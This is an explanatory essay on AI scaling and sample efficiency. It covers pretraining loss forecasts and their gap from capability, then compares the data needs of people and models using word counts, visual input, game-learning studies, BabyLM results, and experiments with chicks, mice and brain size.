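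But its constants describe one way of training, and even a small oversight in the method can distort them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and text by the same factor, about 3.2. They thought the earlier scaling law was wrong partly because Kaplan's team hadn't adjusted the size of the training steps to the length of each run. OpenAI had by then trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount for a model that size under the later law.

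The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, but text collections contain many near-copies, and a model can learn as much from fewer tokens if the developer removes them. A better training algorithm could change any of the constants except E. Halving B, for example, would reduce the loss as much as training on 6.6 times as much data, by the corrected exponent. The old results don't show when somebody will find such an algorithm. Pachocki writes that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in large numbers as soon as 2027, but this is a judgement about research that can't be confirmed from the curve.

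The lowest loss a model can reach is also unknown. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki himself lists this unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss to decide how fast AI should advance. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.65, a model with a loss of 0.76 could improve by 0.11, but if the floor were 0.40, it could improve by 0.36. The two cases would look very similar until models got close to the floor.

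### Better prediction and greater intelligence

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what a model could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

One reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, ten depend on a difficult step of reasoning and the rest are routine. A model that learns the reasoning might raise the probability it gives each of those ten from 10 to 90 percent. This would lower its loss by 0.022, as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. But another model could lower its loss by the same amount by raising the probability of each routine token by about 2 percent, for instance by learning the habits of OpenAI's programmers, and still miss every difficult step.

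Even a very capable model can have a terrible loss. Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite, but it could still solve hard problems.

Reinforcement learning makes the gap between prediction and ability larger. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out this later stage. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the loss of some OpenAI models alongside their scores on a general index of capability:

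| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also predicted text nearly equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

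Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps a lot with hard problems. Yet according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that writing out reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Similarly, a student's exam performance would depend on how she had practised and how long she had to think, as well as how much she had read.

Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress comes from outside pretraining. He used the loss and release date of 19 reasoning models to predict their capability scores. All had downloadable parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models of this kind. That share is considerably uncertain, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent, and it may differ for the leading companies' own models.

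By this estimate, better prediction still accounted for roughly half of the progress. It is therefore odd that OpenAI's loss has fallen so much faster in 2026 while general indexes of capability have shown no similar acceleration. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's hypothesis, proposed in December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without improving as quickly on tests that allow a lot of output.

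## Do people need less data than machines?

A leading model trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. The best methods for using compute in place of data have so far cut the text a model needs by about a factor of ten. If people learn far more from each word than models do, scarce input can't be the main reason human learning is slow, because people already do well with very little of it. But a child also learns from years of sights and sounds, and has a brain shaped by evolution, so comparing word counts may not be fair.

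### Counting words

Patel makes the case for a large gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Frank arrives at almost the same number from a soft upper limit of a million words a month. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) give a range of 100 million to a billion words by the age of 13. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Open models with published figures trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's 200 million words. The ratio reaches a million only near the top of Patel's range.

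Part of this gap exists because a leading model learns about more subjects than any person does. It has to learn facts about the law of fifty countries and most of organic chemistry, and no person's 200 million words cover all of that. The ratio therefore overstates how much more efficiently people learn any one thing.

Patel's second argument avoids this problem. If the first trillions of tokens only give a model the general understanding that people already have, the model should then learn new skills as fast as an educated person does. But a trained model still needs hundreds of experts for each new skill, while a programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work.

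Patel also argues that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting her 16 years of experience before her first lesson. Mileage allows a rough check. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers have driven ten billion miles with its system and Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles by themselves. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 3,600 times the teenager's roughly 93,000 waking hours, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. These totals are a loose guide to training data, since a company need not train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

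### Adding what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to run Meta's AI research, argues that children get far more data than word counts suggest. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives his original calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals through a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes per second. The total is about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest models at the time.

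*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects three of the numbers. Koch and colleagues' measurements imply about ten bits per fibre per second, not ten bytes, which reduces the total by a factor of eight. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so a second eye adds perhaps 20 percent rather than doubling the information. And the largest open text collections have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so her retinas have sent

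10 million × 1.2 × 200 million = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

At four characters per token and one bit per character, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as many bits.

LeCun has since lowered his estimate. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now estimates that a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet each amount to about 100 trillion bytes. The corrected method gives nearly the same figure for the child, 86 trillion bytes.

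The factor of 15 still overstates the child's input relative to the text, because it excludes the predictable part of text but includes most of the predictable part of vision. Branwen argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that an image's content is usually equivalent to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If a child saw an entirely new image every second, at 300 tokens each, she would take in 60 billion tokens by the age of 12, hundreds of times fewer than the text collection contains.

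| What one counts | Child's total by about age 12 | Relative to 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal signals, against information in the text | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 15 times as much |
| Retinal signals, against the text as stored on a computer | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 4 times as much |
| One new image per second | 60 billion tokens | 1/670 |
| Information throughput of ten bits per second | 2 billion bits | 1/80,000 |
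| Words heard and read | 100 million words | 1/300,000 |

The comparison between people and machines changes by a factor of more than four million depending on what one counts, so it can't settle which needs less data. A minute of looking out of a window comes to 720 million bits at the retina, as many as in 1,400 novels of half a million characters each, but nobody learns as much from that minute as from reading the novels.

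LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy. A learner that trains by predicting its input can only learn regularities, and a regularity has to recur. Random static has the most bits per second possible but contains nothing to learn. But LeCun also thinks that much of what the eye receives is too unpredictable to be useful. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that a learner should discard the details it can't predict and predict the rest. Someone who drops a bottle of water can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. A raw bit count includes the drops as well as the fall, and it includes the fall again every time it happens.

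The quality of a child's experience may matter more than its volume. A child who has seen animals and stripes can learn the word "zebra" when somebody points at one, because she only has to attach the word to something she can already pick out. A model that trains only on text has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. This difference would help explain why children need so few words. But it can't be the whole explanation, because blind people become as intelligent as sighted people without the visual data. Branwen adds that training models on images as well as text has not greatly reduced the amount of data they need. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the images leading models train on should also count towards their data.

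### Games without familiar cues

A fairer test would give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and keep people from using what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) came close to this. The researchers had 40 people play a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Nobody explained the rules or the goal, but players finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. A learning program needed about four million. When the researchers changed the graphics so that nothing looked familiar, another 40 people needed about 6,500 key presses, and the program still needed about four million.

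They then made a harder game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, and created versions that each hid one kind of cue. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
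| Dangerous objects look like treats, and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth version, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

General expectations helped players more than specific knowledge. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they could see the objects but couldn't identify them. With every visual cue hidden, they moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay.

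Prior knowledge therefore made people about 11 times faster at this game, a large effect but much smaller than the gap between people and the program. At the same rate of key presses as in the first game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 presses. The program needed nearly 70 times as many to finish an easier game, and the harder one was too large for it. But the players still had some of their prior knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The program was also an early one, and later programs learn from much less play.

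One reader of the LessWrong post mentions a complementary result from 2021, in which researchers gave a program hand-built assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people do. If the report is accurate, ordinary learning methods may be good enough when a learner starts with the right expectations, at least in simple games.

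A learner can also acquire useful expectations from little data. In a 2026 experiment described in the post, Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to work out the rule from what it had seen. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It also did better than a model that had started with ten times as much web text. The gain is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap in data.

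### Practising in imagination

Some programs make up for scarce experience by learning to predict their environment and then practising on those predictions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best. One network turns the screen into a compact summary. A second predicts how the summary and the score will change after each possible action. Before each move, the program uses this learned model to look several steps ahead for a sample of actions and picks the most promising. It then trains itself to choose that action directly next time. It also goes back over old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same moment of play more than once.

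On a standard set of 26 Atari games, the program gets 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, and starts with no knowledge at all. On a scale where 1 is the human reference score, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43. The mean is so much higher because a few enormous wins pull it up. The program beat the human score in 15 of the games, and these are some of its best and worst results:

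| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

It wins mostly at games of quick reactions that award points often, and fails at games where a player has to explore a maze or carry out a long plan before scoring. In nine of the games, people still beat every learning program in the comparison. Knowing what a key or a door is for helps most in those games, so the failures fit Dubey and colleagues' results.

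The Dreamer programs take imagined practice further. According to the LessWrong post, Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. Only 100 of those hours had to include a record of which keys the players pressed. Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data.

People also imagine the consequences of their actions, which could partly explain why they need so little experience. Byrnes objects that imagined practice takes a person time. Someone who plays chess in her head is not paying attention to the world, so the imagined game replaces other input instead of adding to it. A program can fit thousands of imagined hours into two real ones. A person could do this only if her brain ran fast simulations without her noticing, which Byrnes considers implausible. These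 programs therefore show that a machine can learn some games from as little real play as people need, but not that people learn in the same way.

### Language from child-sized text

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, no more than a child encounters. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared how well the best entries told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent.

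For common grammar, then, a machine comes close to human performance on a human amount of text, but it falls further short on rarer constructions. A standard model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of those. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and can handle grammar much as adults do. The models are also trained on the same text repeatedly, sometimes more than ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

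The models learn about equally well from conversations with children and from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and models learn differently. A child may benefit from knowing who is speaking to her and what that person is looking at, which a transcript leaves out.

Grammar is also what small models do best. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter model on the grammar test. But all of them fell short of both that model and people on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. No new entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the average scores of the previous year's winning design.

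### Examples in the prompt

A large trained model can learn from very few examples without changing its parameters, because the text in its context window changes how it processes what comes next. It can often use an invented notation correctly after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar piece of software after reading the instructions. For this kind of learning, it needs about as little data as a person does.

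But models need a lot of data to acquire this ability. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test their small models this way and found that training on 100 million words was not enough for it to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 20 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

This partly reconciles Patel with his critics. A trained model learns a new skill quickly if it can build it from things it already knows, but slowly if the skill requires changes to its parameters. Companies hire experts for skills of the second kind. The biology student can follow a new rule as soon as she has read it, and after a few weeks of practice it becomes part of how she thinks.

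### Choosing what to learn

People can also choose what to learn from, which might reduce how much data they need. Suppose a learner wants to find the temperature at which a substance melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves it, and ten tests are enough. If someone else picks the temperatures at random, she needs on the order of a thousand tests.

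Infants seem to experiment. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw one toy after another off a high chair and watch it fall, at about the age when they learn that unsupported things drop. They are fascinated by a helium balloon, which floats instead.

Branwen is not convinced that such choices explain much, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit of a video game because he found the sound of Mario dying hilarious. A child exploring a new game also seems to act largely at random, while an adult would be more systematic.

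Even a learner who chooses badly gets corrections aimed at her own mistakes. Mayer Martins and colleagues tested such feedback on a small model that wrote stories. A larger model scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. A model that had seen 90 million words of ordinary text, then a million words of input from this exercise, got better scores than one that had seen 500 million words of ordinary text and had no feedback.

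However, the saving is smaller than it looks. The model wrote 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each, so it also learned from up to 33 million tokens of its own writing. The larger model, which was trained on far more text, provided the standard for judging the stories in both training and testing. Feedback barely helped a model trained on only 20 million words, because none of its stories were good enough to build on. Feedback makes practice more efficient once a learner knows the basics, as it does for a pupil with a tutor.

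### A large brain and little data

The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, that is about 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Larger models need less data, so size could explain some of the gap.

The brain is far larger still relative to its data. It has about 750,000 synapses for each of the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood, while a compute-optimal language model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that evolution had good reason to favor a large brain. A developer can get more text more easily than an animal can get a longer life, so it makes sense for the animal to spend energy on a large brain that learns more from each experience.

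Network size also matters for self-driving cars. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, or one for every 4,700 synapses in the driver's brain. A network that small may need a huge amount of driving data to compensate, whatever algorithm it uses.

Patel replies that the factor of ten from unlimited parameters is far too small, so people must be on a different scaling curve. He is right about models trained in the usual way, but the scaling law comes from models trained on far more data per parameter than the brain receives. The ensemble that needed only a tenth of the usual data had 180 parameters per token, and its training method had to be changed to use them. Nobody knows how much data a network with thousands of parameters per token could save if its training suited its size.

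Branwen theorizes that the brain is oversized and learns in very large steps, though he rates this unlikely. The theory would explain why a person can lose half of her brain in early childhood and still develop well, since she would have spare capacity, but such cases are weak evidence of how the brain learns. He suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few, large steps, then testing them on arithmetic and on images designed to fool neural networks.

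### An undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes finds the theory of an enormous brain coherent but doesn't believe it. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm that nobody has found yet. In his view, a machine with human-level intelligence might need no more than "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, even for training. He bases that guess mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs.

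Attempts to copy the brain's way of learning don't support him so far. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but none has clearly beaten the standard method for training neural networks. According to the LessWrong post, most known ways to save data, such as imagined practice, rewritten text and larger models, also require extra compute. The post concludes that training a human-level machine would take at least 1,000 times more computing than the best home graphics chip can provide. However, known methods are only weak evidence of how much compute an undiscovered method would need.

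Byrnes's best argument is about a program that gets 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours behind the wheel. If any existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. This comparison already allows for a teenager's past experience. The post agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. By that estimate, a known algorithm might need no more driving experience than many human drivers have, though still hundreds of times more than a teenager needs to pass the test. It would also need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla.

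## What limits learning in animals?

A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has a brain shaped by evolution, but studies of people alone can't show how much that helps her. Animal studies can help because animals vary far more than people do in brain size, senses and lifespan. Experimenters can also control everything a young animal sees, which they could never do with a child. But species differ in many ways at once, so experiments within one species are usually better evidence than comparisons between species.

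### What a genome can pass on

Many animals have to learn very little. A spider is ready to hunt from birth, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that such animals don't have time to learn these skills by any method, so most of their behaviour must come from their genes. For example, some species of deer mouse dig longer and more complex burrows than others, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

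Evolution favours inherited skills because an animal that is competent at birth has an advantage over one that needs a month of practice to become equally good. Learning helps when the world changes faster than inherited behaviour can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

The human genome is much too small to describe a finished brain. It has about three billion positions, each with one of four chemical letters, or two bits:

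3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits.

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them. Specifying which of the brain's 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

This rules out inheriting a complete wiring diagram, and it also means that parents can't pass on what they have learned by copying the strengths of their synapses into their genes. Evolution can pass on only compact rules for building a brain. A short rule can specify a large network. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size. A very small brain doesn't need this compression. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list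 of its connections would take only about 58,000 bits.

The calculation still allows for a lot of inherited knowledge. One percent of the human genome is 60 million bits, about five times what an adult has learned about English by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate. Nobody knows how much of the genome encodes such knowledge. Zador suggests that the small genome may be useful, because rules compact enough to fit in it are more likely to work in new situations. He argues that evolution could have made our genome bigger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large. This is weak evidence, because a larger genome need not contain more instructions for a brain.

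Inherited structure often speeds learning rather than replacing it. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. In machine learning terms, genes supply a prior. Better recall would not give an animal a prior it lacks, though the animal might learn the same thing from enough experience.

### Chicks that have seen one object

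*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared newborn chicks with neural networks that had similar visual experience. In the original chick experiment, each bird hatched in darkness and spent its first week alone in a chamber with two screens. The only object it saw that week was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks tend to stay close to the first object they see, so the time they spent near each screen showed whether they recognized that object from the new angle.

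The chicks recognized the object from all 11 new angles, although they had previously seen it only from a narrow range of angles. This is hard because two views of the same object could differ more than views of two different objects. The chicks must have learned something general about the object's shape.

Pandey and colleagues then built the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images through the eyes of a simulated chick, a little over two hours of viewing. They trained vision transformers, which process images much as language models process text, to form similar representations of images recorded less than a third of a second apart. Networks of every size recognized the object about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. Networks trained on fewer images did worse.

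Researchers who compared transformers with newborn chicks conclude that transformers don't need more data than a newborn brain. If a brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day. A chick that seems to learn from one example has therefore learned from a great many images of one object.

The comparison favours the networks because the researchers tested them by adding a simple classifier trained with correct labels, usually on views from 11 of the 12 angles. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range of angles. The networks also matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on a single range, but it still had labels for both objects. Without any labels, a network did better than chance. The chicks' scores may also understate what they had learned, because a chick can recognize an object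 and still wander away from it.

Convolutional networks, whose wiring is based on the assumption that neighbouring points in an image belong together, outperformed the transformers by about 7 percent, so inherited structure helped here too. The experiment covers only one visual skill, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that people learn language from far fewer words than models do.

### Mice that learn a maze in an hour

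In laboratory tests, mice often seem to learn very slowly. A mouse may need weeks of training and thousands of attempts to learn which of two responses goes with a signal. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave mice a task closer to life in a burrow. They connected each mouse's cage to a dark maze that branched at 63 junctions into 64 dead ends, and left the animal alone overnight. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water, one drop at a time, at one of the dead ends.

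All ten mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drops, they could run to it from the entrance without a mistake. The route requires six correct choices, each among three options, so it is one of 3^6 = 729 possible sequences, and learning it means acquiring about ten bits of information. The mice therefore learned roughly one bit per reward, compared with one bit in thousands of attempts at the usual task. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning was 1,000 times faster in the maze.

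The mice weren't simply following their own scent. When the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, a scent trail would have led to the wrong end, but three of the four mice tested went to the water first. At least five of the ten thirsty mice improved suddenly. About half an hour after finding the water, one mouse became five times as likely to take long, direct routes to it.

Mice with the same senses and memory can therefore learn a thousand times faster when the task suits them. This is strong evidence that neither sensory input nor storage limits their learning in the usual laboratory task. However, counting only rewards leaves out much of what a mouse learns from, since it makes about 2,000 choices an hour in the maze and can learn the layout before it finds any water. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* similarly reports that mice learned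 the shortest way to shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them. They had to learn the layout, but their tendency to escape quickly was innate.

More surprisingly, mice born without a hippocampus or most of the cortex can still learn a maze. *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) compared these mutant mice with normal mice in a maze that could be rearranged. Normal mice learned a route with nine turns after about ten round trips, and on the second day they needed only about three for a new route. The mutant mice took two to three times as long to solve the maze, but they also learned several routes and got faster at new ones. One still remembered a route after two months.

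A later study, *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), attributes the mutants' delay mainly to inefficient exploration. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus is the part of the brain that learns quickly. The mutants show that a mouse can learn a route quickly without one, and with far less brain than usual. But because they never had a hippocampus, other regions may have taken over its work during development, so the result doesn't show which regions a normal mouse uses.

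### The case for a larger capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a genetic increase in information capacity alone is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and the other abilities that set people apart from other animals. By capacity they mean how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems, such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time.

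Their evidence includes large differences between species on simple tasks:

| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd object out of three (attempts to reach 90% correct) | 203 at ages 3–5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208, monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart (attempts to reach 90% correct) | 30 | Macaques 400 |
| Learning pictures | 2,500 in about five hours | Baboons 3,500–5,000 in three to five years, pigeons 1,000 in 700 sessions |
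| How fast a memory of recent items fades | – | Monkeys 3 times as fast as people, pigeons 9 times |

A larger memory capacity could also produce new kinds of ability. A learner who sees ABAB can notice that AB repeats, but a learner who can hold only three items can't keep the whole pattern in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to search for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner could only memorize them. With a slightly larger memory, the learner could find rules and apply them to new cases.

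A comparison between a child and a bonobo fits this account. Both had started language training at three months, and researchers followed them for nine months from the age of two. The child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water, but he had trouble when a sentence named two things to fetch, such as peas and sweet potatoes.

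The mouse experiments are a reason to be cautious about the table. If changing the task can alter a mouse's learning speed a thousandfold, a tenfold difference between chimpanzees and children could partly reflect how well the task suits each species. People chose the tasks, and the children already had some language. The reasoning may also be circular, because researchers infer capacity mostly from the kind of performance it is supposed to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

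Their argument gives only limited support to the claim about intelligence. The capacity they describe concerns working memory and learning speed more than sensory input or durable storage. They also explicitly make no argument about differences within a species. A larger capacity that evolved along with the rest of the brain might be much more useful than extra memory given to an adult.

### Special abilities and culture

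Many researchers instead explain human intelligence by a special adaptation, such as understanding what others think, reasoning about relations, or recursion (putting one phrase inside another). Cantlon and Piantadosi object that other animals have simple versions of these abilities. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. A special adaptation for language also wouldn't explain why people are better at remembering pictures. But even if apes have part of an ability, evolution may have later improved it specifically in humans, so both kinds of change may have happened.

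Another explanation is culture. People learn from one another unusually well, so knowledge builds up over generations and children don't have to rediscover it. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of opening a puzzle box from others, but only the human children learned all three. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised with a lot of human teaching don't reach the level of a human child, and a learner needs enough capacity to benefit from teaching.

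Capacity and culture could reinforce each other. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The total then levels off at

1 / (1 − r).

If half the knowledge survives each time, the total never exceeds two units. The limit rises to ten if 90 percent survives, and to 100 if 99 percent does. A small improvement in learning from others can therefore greatly increase what a society knows, even if nobody gets better at solving unfamiliar problems. In the model, growth still stops unless the share that survives keeps rising or each generation discovers more than the last. Writing increased both retention and discovery, by preserving knowledge outside the brain and letting people work on problems too large to hold in mind.

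### Large brains and large bodies

Even if capacity matters, brain size is an unreliable guide to intelligence, because large animals have large brains whether or not they are especially clever. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison suggested that this is partly because a larger body has more skin, and so more sensory signals to process. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape has four times the skin and eight times the weight. Jerison's figures implied that its brain would also be about four times as large, though later analyses put the increase closer to five times.

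Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, point out that large animals also need larger neurons. They argue that a bigger brain mostly contains more copies of the same circuits, which gives sharper senses, more parallel processing and more storage but is unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour, and that how circuits connect may matter more than brain size. Simulations suggest that some insect abilities, such as judging small numbers, may need very few neurons.

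Blind children have better working memories than sighted children, but their overall scores are about the same, which only partly supports the inference that a brain with less sensory input to process has more room for thought. Human behaviour carries ten bits per second, far less than the senses take in, and this gap is evidently not unique to people. Zheng and Meister analysed recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn as its surroundings rotated. Its steering carried 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system conveys about the same motion. The total must be higher for a fly in free flight, which controls more than one kind of movement.

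Neuron counts are more informative than brain weight, but only if they cover the right part of the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain is three times as large as a person's and has 257 billion neurons. But 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's specialized senses and movements may explain this concentration. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that the elephant's cerebral cortex has twice the volume of a person's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. Elephants also do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognizing themselves in mirrors.

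Counts of human neurons are uncertain. The usual total is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Depending on which average is used, people have about two to four times as many cortical neurons as elephants.

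Crows and their relatives are capable despite their small brains, perhaps because those brains hold many neurons. *Bird brains* reports that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them are in the forebrain. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the outer forebrain were more inventive. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* cites the suggestion that extra neurons let crows and apes learn abstract tasks faster than pigeons do. These correlations support Cantlon and Piantadosi, but species with more neurons also differ in diet, social life and wiring, so neuron number may not be the cause.

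### Computation multiplied by learning time

Some forecasters of AI combine brain size with length of life in one simple rule. They propose that ability depends on

computation per second × time spent learning.

The product corresponds to the compute used to train a neural network. The rule puts animals in broadly the right order, from worms to bees, then cats and ravens, then people. This is only weak support for the rule, because animals with larger brains usually live longer, and many other rules would give the same order.

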